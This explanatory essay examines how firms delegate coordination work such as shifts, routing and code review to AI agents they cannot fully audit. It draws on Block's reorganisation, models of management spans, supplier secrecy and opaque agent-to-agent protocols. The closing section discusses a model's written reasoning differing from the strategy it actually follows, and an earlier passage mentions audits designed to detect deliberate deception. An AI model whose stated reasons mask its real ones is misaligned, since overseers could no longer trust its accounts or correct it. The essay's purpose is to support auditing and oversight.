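# Delegating coordination to AI systems that the organisation cannot audit

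## Coordination, delegation and audit: what the words mean

Delegating coordination to an AI system means giving software the job of fitting people's work together: telling each person what they need to know, sharing out staff and stock, putting jobs in order, and deciding who gives way when two jobs conflict. Managers, planners and dispatchers used to do all of this, but firms have begun to pass parts of it to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models (AI models trained on very large amounts of text) that can act on their own outputs. Often nobody in the firm can inspect how the agent does the work, because the supplier withholds access, because no one can reliably read the model's reasoning, or because the firm has lost track of how its own activities depend on one another. People disagree about whether a firm should rely on such an agent. Some of that disagreement comes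 from the word "audit", which covers several different examinations, and a firm may be able to carry out only some of them.

An invented distributor with 12 warehouses and 400 drivers has bought an agent that makes 20,000 assignments a day, deciding where stock goes, who works each shift and which driver makes each delivery. If a dispatcher spent thirty seconds checking each assignment, one day's output would take 167 hours to check, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The assignments therefore take effect without anyone approving them individually, and the company is responsible for the results.

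### What coordination consists of

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". One activity depends on another when it needs the other's output, timing or resources. A driver cannot leave until someone has loaded the van, and two drivers cannot take the same van. Activities that do not depend on one another need no coordination. Malone and Crowston intended the definition to be broad enough to include bargaining between people with conflicting interests. They also remarked that good coordination is "nearly invisible". Passengers, for example, rarely think about gate allocation unless their plane has sat on the runway for hours. This makes a coordinating agent harder to judge, because there is little to observe when coordination goes well.

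Several older definitions placed dependencies between people or departments. Malone and Crowston placed them between tasks. As Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005) explained in *Coordination Theory*, this lets an analyst move a task from one worker to another and see what changes. Their worked example is a restaurant, where eating depends on cooking. The waiter manages that dependency by taking the order, noticing when the food is ready and carrying the plate. If a cook's shout or a pager alerts the waiter instead, the mechanism changes but the dependency remains. The same holds when an agent replaces a dispatcher. Someone still has to load the vans before they leave, whether or not anyone in the firm remembers how the dispatcher made sure of it.

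Critics have objected that this is a vocabulary rather than a theory because it contains no laws. Crowston and colleagues largely concede that it has no laws, but reply that theories also need concepts. Concepts are enough for working out what an agent has taken over.

Malone and Crowston listed common dependencies and the ways people manage them. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) add what is needed when interests conflict or conditions change. Together, the two lists cover most of the coordination functions in a distributor's day.

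| Coordination function | Why it arises | Ways to manage it | At the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | One activity needs to know what another has produced, or that it has finished | Notification, tracking | Telling a driver that the van is ready |
| Allocating scarce resources | Several activities need the same people, money or space | First come first served, priority order, budgets, a manager's decision, bidding | Choosing which warehouse gets the last 40 pallets |
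| Ordering tasks | One task must finish before another starts, or two must happen together | Sequencing, scheduling, synchronisation | Loading vans in order of departure |
| Settling clashes | People or units want incompatible things | Negotiation, authority, escalation | Two customers want the same early slot |
| Handling exceptions | Conditions change while work is under way | Adapting the plan, escalation | A driver falls ill at eleven |

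Assigning people to jobs is a form of allocation, because it divides up their time. A firm could therefore use any of the allocation methods. A manager could choose who does each job, the first free driver could take it, or drivers could bid for it. These methods treat people quite differently, and a firm that cannot inspect how its agent decides may not know which method the agent's assignments most resemble.

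The difficulty of the work depends more on how the dependencies connect than on how many there are. Barres and colleagues take three patterns from the organisation theorist James Thompson. Under pooled interdependence, units work separately towards a common result, as when each warehouse serves its own region. Under sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input, as with picking, loading and driving. Under reciprocal interdependence, each activity feeds the other, so both must keep adjusting. The distributor has this too, because the best routes and the best place for the stock depend on each other.

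Having one agent decide for all 12 warehouses is also a choice of structure. Malone and Smith used queueing theory to compare central assignment with decentralised schemes, such as markets in which workers bid for tasks. Central assignment had lower coordination costs than the decentralised market but was more vulnerable to processor failures. Malone and Crowston acknowledge that these models leave out much about real organisations, but the trade-off applies to a distributor that replaces a dozen dispatch desks with one system.

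### How an agent works

A language model on its own turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside software, called the harness, that runs a loop. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. "Plans" here means that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it. The harness gives the model tools, permissions and memory, turns its outputs into actions such as posting a shift to a driver's phone, and may pause at checkpoints for a person's approval. (Reid and colleagues call the added tools and memory the scaffold; here they are part of the harness.) The harness can also store a trace, which is the record of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and actions. At the distributor,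 one pass through the loop might start from the overnight orders, query the stock table and move two pallets from warehouse 4 to warehouse 9. The next pass would schedule the vans around that transfer.

An agent's autonomy is how much it may do between approvals. A coordinating agent performs a coordination function and can act on its decisions without having each one approved. The boundary of this category is not sharp. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) contrasts a highly agentic procurement agent, which matches invoices and raises exceptions without approval in between, with a classifier that only scores an application for a human to decide.

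### Tools, authority and suppliers

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, which brings accountability for outcomes. The distributor has delegated, because its agent's assignments direct drivers without a person deciding on each one. A dispatcher who looks over the routes that planning software produces before sending them out is using a tool.

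The borderline is less clear than it sounds. Barres and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority rests partly on having the relevant knowledge. Suppose the distributor made a dispatcher click "approve" on every assignment. The agent would be a tool again on paper, but with four seconds for each click, the dispatcher would have formal authority and hardly any real authority.

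Outsourcing differs from delegation because it concerns who provides the system. A firm can delegate authority to an agent that its own engineers built, or outsource without delegating by renting a plain tool from a supplier. Many firms will do both in a single purchase. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found suppliers offering ready-made agents through products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, or tailoring agents with engineers who work inside the customer's business. These services are attractive because the customer needs no technical expertise of its own, but the firm may then have delegated authority to a system that only another company can inspect.

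### Why coordination is hard to check by its output

If a firm has an agent translate a contract, a bilingual lawyer can check the translation on its own. The distributor's agent produces a pattern of activity across 400 drivers and 12 warehouses. Sending one driver to the coast may be lawful, feasible and apparently sensible, but still be a mistake because it leaves warehouse 7 with nobody certified to drive the refrigerated van. Inspecting that assignment alone would not reveal the mistake, which lies in how the assignments fit together.

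Barres and colleagues draw a related distinction between organisational difficulty and technical difficulty, which is the difficulty of a task whose inputs, objective and authority are given. Their example of organisational difficulty is a human resources employee who must determine service dates for a group of staff after a merger, by a deadline. The calculation may be trivial, but the inputs are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant's files and former employees' memories, and some of them conflict and some are confidential. An agent can reach the right answer and still fail the organisation by skipping a required approval or by acting too late for others to adjust.

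Standard tests mostly leave out coordination. Of 522 prominent AI benchmarks that Barres and colleagues examined, 118 claimed to include any of six organisational features, such as dependence between tasks or divided authority, and about half of those claimed only one. Coverage is growing, with a third of the benchmarks published in 2026 claiming at least one feature. The exact counts deserve some caution because a language model did the coding, although it had to give a quotation for every positive label. The low count means that a high benchmark score is usually weak evidence that agents coordinate well. It is not evidence that they coordinate badly, because it describes the tests and not the models.

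Tomašev and colleagues list traits that affect how safely one can delegate a task, including how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how much context it requires. Coordination requires a lot of context, and a van that has left with the wrong load is expensive to call back. Some results are easy to verify. Ordinary software can confirm within seconds that no driver has two shifts at once and that every delivery has a van. This is a real argument for delegating, because a firm can enforce hard limits without understanding the agent at all. The quality of the plan is harder to check. Reid and colleagues observe that long-horizon planning has no ground truth against which to check whether a plan was optimal, and that early errors compound. The first claim is a little too strong for narrow problems, where optimisation software can sometimes calculate how far a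 plan falls short of the best one. But it can do so only for an objective that someone has written down, and dispatchers seldom write down their sense of which customers will forgive a late delivery.

### Audit and assurance

*Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the facts meet set criteria. An audit therefore requires criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow these to come from many sources, including laws, standards and the firm's own policies, and distinguish audits by who conducts them. First-party audits are internal. In second-party audits, a customer examines its supplier. Certification bodies and regulators carry out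 third-party audits. "Independent" therefore covers everyone from internal auditors to regulators, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to grade independence.

An audit is supposed to provide assurance, though tests and other evidence can provide it too. The current definition of assurance, in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim must be true or false, and must concern a clearly defined property under stated conditions for a stated time. "The agent coordinates well" does not meet these requirements, but "On ordinary weekdays this quarter, the agent assigns no driver more than the legal hours" does, and the distributor could gather evidence for it tomorrow. The standard excludes services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, and a coordinating agent is such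 a service. Its definition of assurance is still useful here, but the vocabulary around it was made for things that change less.

Authors use "audit" differently, and the difference matters to a buyer. ISO's guidelines apply the word to management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for the ongoing combination of technical and procedural review. So a supplier may truthfully report that it has passed an audit when the auditor examined its procedures but did not look at any assignments.

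### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor of the distributor's agent might want to know four things:

1. What did the system do? Which driver got which delivery, when, and on what information?
2. Why did it do it? What led to this assignment and not another?
3. Would another decision have been better, given what the firm knew at the time?
4. What will it do in new conditions, such as a strike, a thirteenth warehouse or a new version of the model?

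Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A complete trace would show most of what the system did. It might also include the model's stated reason for an assignment, but that may not be the actual reason. To judge whether another decision would have been better, the firm must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which it may be able to do without knowing the agent's reasons. A year of good results under normal demand is weak evidence of how the system would perform during a strike.

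"Cannot audit" is therefore a matter of degree. The distributor might know exactly what its agent did and have a fair idea whether the results beat the old dispatch desk, but have no reliable account of why the agent acted as it did. That was partly true of the dispatchers too, who often could not put their reasoning into words. The missing explanation hardly matters for a claim about legal driving hours, but it matters a good deal for a claim that the agent will treat drivers fairly after the next model update.

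Examinations also vary in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most advanced models. The lowest takes a few weeks and relies largely on what the company states. It can catch obvious problems but not differences between the company's documentation and its practice. At the second level, an auditor spends several months and reproduces some of the company's own tests. This can expose sloppiness or selective reporting, but not problems in anything the auditor didn't sample. The third level requires years of engagement and full access to the models. The highest is meant to detect deliberate deception, and the paper estimated that it was infeasible in January 2026. Costs range from roughly $300,000 for the lowest level to several million dollars a year for the highest.

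These levels were not designed for companies like the distributor, which only uses a model that someone else built, but the limits still apply to it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit of such a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. The distributor's own warehouse records cannot replace that second audit, however thorough they are.

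## How and why firms hand coordination to AI

The invented distributor had good reasons to buy its agent. Its dispatch desks used to phone one another about spare vans and short stock, and each desk made decisions using whatever it had heard by then. The agent works from one current set of records for all 12 warehouses and can rearrange the afternoon's routes within minutes when a driver falls ill in the morning. If vans leave fuller and customers wait less, a sensible manager might accept that nobody can explain a particular assignment.

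Some executives want AI to do much more than speed up dispatching. They think it can do the coordinating that layers of managers do now, so that a large company would need hardly any managers between its top and its front line.

### Hierarchy as a way of routing information

Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha made that case in their March 2026 essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. Dorsey runs Block, the American payments company behind Cash App and Square. Botha is an investor at Sequoia Capital, the venture capital firm that published the essay.

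Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century of eighty men, six centuries made a cohort, and ten cohorts made a legion of about 5,000. Each commander gathered information from below and relayed decisions from above. Dorsey and Botha attribute this structure to a limit on how many people one leader can manage, which they put at three to eight. The number of people who report to a manager is called the span of control. When spans are narrow, a growing organisation has to add layers, and each added layer slows the flow of information.

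According to Dorsey and Botha, the Prussian general staff, the American railroads of the 1850s and the modern corporation all inherited this hierarchical arrangement. Companies that tried to abandon it mostly failed to grow without it. Spotify moved back towards conventional management, and the games company Valve found its flat structure hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha conclude that these companies lacked the technology to replace hierarchy. They argue that AI can replace it by keeping a continuously updated picture of the whole business and giving each person the relevant part directly.

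The failed experiments are weaker evidence than they look. A flat company might also go back to hierarchy because people quarrel over money and staff, and faster information would not end those quarrels.

A firm needs fewer layers of management when each manager has more reports. If each manager has s reports, one layer of managers can cover s people, two layers can cover s × s, and so on, so a firm with n staff needs about log(n)/log(s) layers, rounded up. A firm with 6,000 staff therefore needs five layers if each manager has 7 reports (4.5, rounded up), but only three if each has 50 (2.2, rounded up). A message that travels to the top and back down passes through ten handovers in the firm with five layers and six in the firm with three.

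The number of managers falls much faster than the number of layers. At a span of 7, the firm needs 858 first-line managers, then 123, 18, 3 and 1 in the layers above, for a total of 1,003. At a span of 50, it needs 120 first-line managers, then 3 and 1, for a total of 124. Most of the posts that disappear are therefore those of managers who supervise front-line staff directly, although Dorsey and Botha write mainly about middle management.

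None of this proves that one person can manage 50 people. Whether they can depends on how managers spend their time, and routing information is only part of what they do.

### Block's design

Dorsey and Botha describe a company made of four parts. *Capabilities* are basic financial functions such as payments, lending, card issuing and payroll. *World models* are continuously updated representations, one of the company and one of its customers. An *intelligence layer* combines capabilities into an offer for a particular customer at a particular moment. *Interfaces*, such as Cash App and Square, deliver the offer.

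The company world model is meant to replace managers' reports. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code and plans already exist as digital records. AI is supposed to use these records to track what people are building, what is holding them up and where the resources are. The customer world model draws on transactions, which Dorsey and Botha consider more reliable than surveys because they show what people do with their money.

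In their main example, a restaurant is heading for a seasonal dip in cash. The intelligence layer detects the pattern, puts together a short-term loan with a suitable repayment schedule, and offers it before the owner has looked for one. No product manager planned that offer. If the layer lacks a capability it needs to assemble a solution, that capability goes onto the list of things to build. Customers' needs would then set the company's priorities, a job that product managers and their superiors used to do.

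People fill three roles. Individual contributors build and run the parts of the system. Directly responsible individuals (DRIs) each own a problem, such as the loss of merchants in one segment over 90 days, and can draw staff from several teams to solve it. Player-coaches still write code or design products while they help colleagues develop, and they replace managers whose main job was passing information along. Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent middle layer.

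Dorsey and Botha reserve some decisions for people: ethical decisions, novel situations, and cases where a mistake could threaten the company's existence. The list is sensible, but someone or something has to recognise that a situation is novel before a person can take it over. If the system does this, it also determines which decisions people get to make. Dorsey and Botha do not explain how staff would discover that the company model was wrong. They also give no rule for when two DRIs want the same lending team in the same week, the kind of conflict that a shared boss used to settle.

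They do admit that Block is in the early stages and that parts of the design will probably break before they work.

### What has happened at Block

Block cut its workforce in February 2026, a month before the essay appeared. The cuts exceeded 40% of staff and led to about $495 million in restructuring costs, according to the Taiwanese news report *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (商傳媒, 2026). By August, Dorsey was telling investors that Block shipped products faster with nearly half its staff gone and that other businesses could copy the strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

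The May shareholder letter in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the tools. An agent named Builderbot checks proposed changes to Block's software against a broad view of its systems. This is coordination in the strict sense, because one engineer's change can break something another engineer relies on. In the first two weeks of April, Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed more than 90% of the proposed changes to live software. Builderbot also made 15% of the changes with a person involved only in the final decision to release them. How much control people keep depends on how closely they read a change before releasing it.

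For customers, Block has released Moneybot for Cash App users and Managerbot for merchants. These come closest to the intelligence layer described in the essay. They detect patterns such as rising food costs and prompt the customer to act, and these prompts start about 70% of the conversations. So far, much of the layer's work is making suggestions that the customer decides whether to follow.

Block has since begun to offer its way of working to others. In July it released Buzz, an open-source workspace that agents join as members and that logs every action under the agent's own identity (PYMNTS, *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*, 2026). In November it launched Builderlab, a commercial platform built on Buzz. Faye (2026) reports in *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* that the launch showed agents as named, "auditable" teammates. The log can show what an agent did, but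 an auditor would want to know more than that. Dorsey also has a commercial reason to promote this way of working, since Block now sells a platform for it.

Block's financial results in 2026 have been good by the measures it prefers and less good by others. The table draws on Block's letter, a report on the second quarter by SiliconANGLE (2026), and two reports on the third quarter, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) and *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Gross profit is revenue minus direct costs. Adjusted operating income leaves out items such as restructuring charges.

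| Quarter of 2026 | Gross profit (change on the year) | Adjusted operating income | Less favourable figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.91 billion (+27%) | $728 million | Net loss of $309 million |
| Second | $3.17 billion (+25%) | $864 million | Net income of $89 million, against $538 million a year earlier |
| Third | $3.23 billion (+22%) | $923 million | $435 million in legal, restructuring and other charges; credit losses up 66% to $602 million |

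Block expected the fourth quarter to be the first in which it earned revenue directly from AI tools.

### Why Block's results do not settle the question

Critics have accused Block of "AI-washing", or presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI. Block began building goose, the harness for its agents, in early 2024, two years before the job cuts, so it did not invent an AI strategy to excuse them. But a company that dismisses 40% of its staff saves their wages whether or not software has taken over their work, and the damage from losing them may take longer than three quarters to appear.

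Lending is another obvious source of the profits. 24/7 Wall St. attributes almost all of the third-quarter rise in adjusted operating income to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million from a year earlier and gross profit rose by about $580 million, while spending on product development fell by 11%, or about $80 million. Even if AI made that entire saving possible, it would be a small part of the improvement.

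The lending boom started too early for Block's reorganisation to have caused it. New consumer lending was already up 82% on a year earlier in the first quarter, and most of that quarter had passed before the cuts could have had much effect. Better coordination might still have helped the lending business grow by letting Block release and adjust its loans more quickly.

Block's engineering figures come closer to measuring coordination, but they have problems too. By mid-April, each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live software as in January, though there were fewer engineers. If their number fell by 40%, in line with the company as a whole, the total number of changes rose by only about half, and AI might have split the work into smaller changes. The rate of incidents after a change fell by more than 70% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, which counts against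 the idea that Block became faster by being careless. But Block credits both AI and a broader effort to improve reliability, and much of the fall came before the reorganisation.

A convincing test would compare teams with and without the company world model. Block could have given it to some teams six months before others, then measured how often work stalled, how many priorities conflicted and how many projects two teams had both built. A company that changes its staff numbers, structure and software all at once cannot tell from its accounts which change mattered.

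### How far AI could widen a manager's span

Economic theory can at least show what would have to be true for Dorsey and Botha to be right. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) starts from the time a manager spends on each team member. AI can reduce the routine part of that time, such as collecting progress reports, but another part remains because some decisions still need a person. These are decisions where work could go in materially different directions and nobody can easily try the alternatives before committing. In a newsroom, for instance, AI could draft routine items, but an editor would still have to decide whether to run a contested story.

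Farach, an economist at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, puts this into a formula for the share of a manager's time that each report takes:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share before AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, γ is how effectively that AI removes routine work, and f is the share that AI cannot remove. A manager can handle at most 1/c people. As K grows, c falls towards f and the largest possible span rises towards 1/f, so spans can widen without limit only if f is zero.

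In one of Farach's illustrations, each direct report initially takes 30% of a manager's time, so a manager can handle about 3. AI can reduce the time per report to no less than 6%. With γ set to 1 and K to 10, a manager can handle about 12 direct reports, and adding more AI never raises that number above 17.

Combining the floor with the earlier layer arithmetic shows how demanding a span of 50 is. The table assumes that managers are identical and spend their entire 40-hour week on their direct reports.

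| Time each report still needs per week | Floor (f) | Largest span | Layers for 6,000 staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours 43 minutes | 0.143 | 7 | 5 | 1,003 |
| 4 hours 48 minutes | 0.12 | 8 | 5 | 859 |
| 2 hours 24 minutes | 0.06 | 16 | 4 | 402 |
| 48 minutes | 0.02 | 50 | 3 | 124 |

A manager who works 40 hours a week and has 50 direct reports has at most 48 minutes a week for each of them. That time has to cover every hard decision, disagreement and career conversation. It may be enough in a call centre but far too little in a hospital.

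Farach's formula has no term for checking the AI. More AI always reduces the time spent on routine coordination, which assumes that managers can trust its reports and assignments. That assumption is the main worry when the firm cannot audit the system. Suppose managers at the 48-minute firm have to spend another 24 minutes a week per direct report checking that the agent has not misrouted anything. The floor rises from 0.02 to 0.03, and the largest span drops from 50 to 33. But a firm with quick, reliable checks would keep most of the benefit, even if nobody understood how the agent worked.

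Farach assumes the floors rather than measuring them, so the model cannot predict how many managers a real firm needs. Part of the motivation for the model comes from a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, in which AI models choose between alternatives in software and research projects. The AI models averaged 62.3% when the deciding evidence had appeared before the choice, but 21.0% when finding out which alternative was better took substantial further work. Farach warns against inferring a permanent floor from these scores, partly because training and advice from earlier attempts raised them. Still, the results suggest that a firm should first delegate decisions for which its records already contain the relevant evidence.

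Under Farach's assumptions, a manager's pay rises with the size of the team, so if AI initially helps the most skilled managers more, their pay rises faster than other managers'. The gap eventually closes if everyone faces the same floor, because all managers reach the same limit, but it can last if the floors differ.

### When checking costs more than connecting

Klein and Wieczorek (2026) share this hope in *The Headless Firm*, but they expect many companies to break up into small specialist providers connected by AI agents, whereas Dorsey and Botha imagine one intelligence at the centre of a company. Klein and Wieczorek founded Mantix, which builds software for this market, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

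Klein and Wieczorek start from the cost of making separate systems work together. If every pair of 30 providers needs its own connection, someone has to maintain 435 connections, and a thirty-first provider adds 30 more. If all of them use one shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests and results, 30 connections are enough and a new provider adds only one. Klein and Wieczorek argue that coordination costs would then grow with the number of tasks the system handles rather than the number of possible connections. They call the result a headless firm because a thin layer of protocols and rules separates the people who state what they want from the agents that carry it out.

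Someone still has to check the work. For a task that involves k providers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as:

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first term covers checks on each provider's own work. If the firm can reuse the same tests across many tasks, γ (unrelated to Farach's γ) is below 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of providers. The second term covers checks on whether the providers' results fit together. Here q is the share of providers whose results depend on one another, and b and d set the cost of each kind of check.

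Suppose b and d equal 1 and γ equals one half. The term for dependence between results then matters most as providers are added. If no results depend on one another, going from 4 providers to 16 raises the work of checking from 2 to 4. If a tenth of them do, it rises from 3.6 to 29.6, a more than eightfold increase.

Even if q stays constant, the cost of checking in Klein and Wieczorek's design grows with the square of the task's width. They understate this problem by saying that the design loses its advantage if q, a share that cannot exceed 1, rises in proportion to the number of providers. The design needs tasks that involve many providers to have almost no dependencies between those providers.

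This limit matters a great deal for coordination, which consists of managing dependencies. Testing the distributor's assignments one at a time would never reveal that warehouse 7 had lost its only certified driver. Klein and Wieczorek recognise the limit. They expect their design to work where agents mostly read information or make reversible changes, and to fail in safety-critical control and in financial ledgers whose entries must always agree. Much of the distributor's work falls between these, because the distributor can easily change a shift on a screen but cannot undo a van's departure.

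Klein and Wieczorek make three further assumptions about verification: firms can judge agents by their outcomes without watching how they work, the tests are reusable, and the firm has a machine-readable description of how its work really happens, including the exceptions. They do not demonstrate that the tests are reusable, and they think most firms lack such a description because so much of the process exists only in people's habits and memories. Their evidence for the theory is so far anecdotal, such as shorter times for connecting new tools.

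Errors also put a lower limit on cost. If an agent makes a $50,000 mistake once in 10,000 actions, the expected loss is $5 per action, even when running the model costs a fraction of a cent. Better models make mistakes less often but don't reduce the value at risk in each transaction.

Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to favour larger firms in industries where knowledge changes slowly, because it makes internal supervision cheaper. They think logistics and manufacturing are such industries, and do not expect them to fragment. On their theory, the distributor should keep its 12 warehouses together and might well buy a competitor.

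### What earlier tools did to management

Evidence from many firms exists for older software such as Jira and Smartsheet, which lets colleagues share plans, see one another's progress and divide up work. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026) studied these tools in 3,017 listed American companies, which it followed from 2010 to 2019.

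The study distinguishes tools that help managers supervise, for instance by monitoring more people at once, from tools that help peers coordinate, so that fewer problems reach a manager. Both reduce the number of managers a firm needs, but only tools for peers reliably move decisions down to the staff. With tools for supervision, fewer managers may exercise the same control over everyone.

Gulati and colleagues used a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes at companies that adopted the tools with changes at companies that did not. They estimated the share of managers from online career profiles and used job advertisements to detect the tools and signs of decentralisation. After adoption, the share of managers fell by 3.2%, equivalent to a firm going from 100 managers to about 97 with the same number of staff. Phrases suggesting that ordinary recruits would work with more autonomy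 became 5% to 7% more common in job advertisements. Together, these results are consistent with the tools helping peers coordinate.

The comparison makes this better evidence than one company's accounts, but firms chose when to adopt the tools, and those that did may have been planning to reorganise anyway. Firms that advertise for self-directed people may not let them direct themselves. The count of managers also leaves out first-line supervisors, who hold most of the posts that wider spans would remove. All the data predate today's agents, which can decide who does what, whereas Jira mostly showed people what others were doing.

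A coordinating agent does not fit neatly on either side of the distinction. Dorsey and Botha present the company world model as a tool for peers, because it gives individual contributors the context to decide for themselves. The distributor's agent replaces dispatchers without giving drivers any new decisions to make, so authority moves from the dispatchers to the software. The number of managers would fall in both firms, so whether AI has freed the staff or only replaced the people who direct them depends on who makes which decisions.

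### How much coordination firms delegate

Some evidence links AI adoption to flatter firms. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which found that firms removed management layers after adopting AI. This finding is consistent with the direction of Dorsey and Botha's argument, but it does not show whether AI took over the coordination, the remaining staff absorbed it, or some of it stopped happening.

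Figures on AI use are a poor measure of how much firms delegate to AI. By April 2026, every employee at Block used AI tools, but a person still decided whether to release software changes, even those that Builderbot had made nearly alone. A survey of AI use would put Block at 100%, but the share of software changes that go live without anyone's approval would be far lower.

Even that lower figure would cover only software changes. To measure how much coordination a firm has delegated, a researcher would have to count the decisions about shifts, budgets, priorities and disputes that a system makes without a person. At the distributor this would be easy, since all 20,000 daily assignments are made that way. It would be harder at a firm where managers formally approve the agent's proposals, because the researcher would also have to find out how often managers change them.

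## Why a firm cannot see how the system coordinates

The distributor can easily count its agent's decisions, but learning how the agent reaches them will be much harder. The supplier may withhold access, and the model's reasoning may be unintelligible even to people who can inspect all of it. The distributor may also lack structural understanding, which is knowledge of how its own activities depend on one another and how the agent manages those dependencies.

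Removing one of these barriers does not remove the others. If the supplier published its model, the model's reasoning would be no easier to read. Even a perfect account of that reasoning would mean little to a manager who had forgotten why warehouse 7 needs a certified driver. Each barrier also makes different audit questions harder to answer: what the system did, why it did it, whether another decision would have been better, and what it will do in new conditions.

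### What the supplier keeps to itself

The distributor sees the agent's inputs, such as orders and stock figures, and its outputs, such as shifts and routes. It does not normally see the model's internal workings, how the supplier trained it, or the system prompt (the supplier's standing instructions, which the software adds to every request). The supplier can change any of these, and the distributor may first learn of an update when the routes look different.

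Sometimes the supplier could not answer the distributor's questions either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed agents that combine a model, plug-ins and smaller agents from several companies. A supervisor may see only the final output when the important event was an earlier tool call, and another company may control the logs of that call.

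Suppliers have reasons to keep their instructions and logs secret. The instructions may be the main thing that distinguishes their product from a competitor's, and the logs can contain other customers' data. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, try to work around this with an inventory of what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate. Dutta and Moharir think a scheme that required full disclosure of proprietary prompts would fail in practice, so suppliers may mark fields as unknown. Instead of the prompt itself, the inventory can hold a hash, a short code that changes whenever the prompt does. The distributor would then know that the supplier had edited its instructions, but not how.

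Dutta and Moharir tried the inventory on 13 open-source agents. It covered all the risk categories they considered relevant, while an ordinary list of software components covered 10.5% of them. Full coverage is unsurprising because they both chose the categories and designed the inventory. But a buyer can fairly conclude that a component list reveals little about what an agent may do.

Without better access, a firm may be unable to tell a fault from a policy. Suppose the agent stops giving drivers more than nine hours' work a day, although the distributor's rules allow ten. The model may be misreading the shift data. The supplier may have added an instruction to avoid tiring drivers, or switched to a cheaper model that plans less tightly. The distributor would see the same short shifts in each case. Sending the same request 50 times might expose a random error, because the answers would vary,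 but a systematic error repeats as reliably as a policy. The difference matters because the distributor can ask the supplier to repair a fault, but may have to negotiate over a policy or accept it.

Lack of access mostly prevents the distributor from predicting how the system will behave under new conditions, because its instructions may change overnight. It also hides many possible reasons for a decision. But the distributor still has its own delivery records, whether or not the supplier cooperates.

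### Agents that cooperate without showing their workings

Some of the secrecy is deliberate. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one company's agent give work to another's. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among its goals letting agents exchange information without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this opaque execution in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*.

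Suppose the distributor is short of a van and wants an outside haulier to cover a route. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, describes four objects that the two companies' agents would use. The haulier's agent publishes an Agent Card, which lists its capabilities, its address and how to log in. The distributor's agent sends a Message with the route and the time. The job becomes a Task, with an identification number and a state that changes as the work proceeds. At the end, the haulier's agent returns an Artifact, such as a booking confirmation.

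The distributor can store all of that and still miss an important decision by the haulier's agent. The agent might have passed the job to a subcontractor, or put it behind a larger customer's order. In either case, the distributor would see only a task in progress.

Rival hauliers would be unlikely to join a network that made them reveal how they rank their customers. This design keeps those rankings private and lets a haulier replace its model without asking its partners to change anything. Xiong and colleagues recognise these advantages but warn that opacity makes it harder to find faults, verify work and decide who is liable. They expect firms to need fuller records than the protocol guarantees.

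A2A allows agents to hide their plans but does not require them to, so a haulier could agree to share more. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues point out, each company's logs stay within that company. The distributor then cannot fully establish even what the system did, because part of the system belongs to someone else.

### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

Even if the supplier gave the distributor the model, its instructions and a complete trace, the distributor might still not know why the model chose a particular driver. The trace would probably include the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. For one assignment, that text might be "Driver 212 is nearest and has hours to spare." Both facts could be true without being the reason for the assignment. The model might tend to pick names near the top of a list, and it might have written an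 equally sensible sentence about whichever driver was listed there.

Reid and colleagues treat it as well established that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows, but they still regard that reasoning as one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. The model uses the text to work towards its answer, and it cannot complete some tasks without writing certain steps down.

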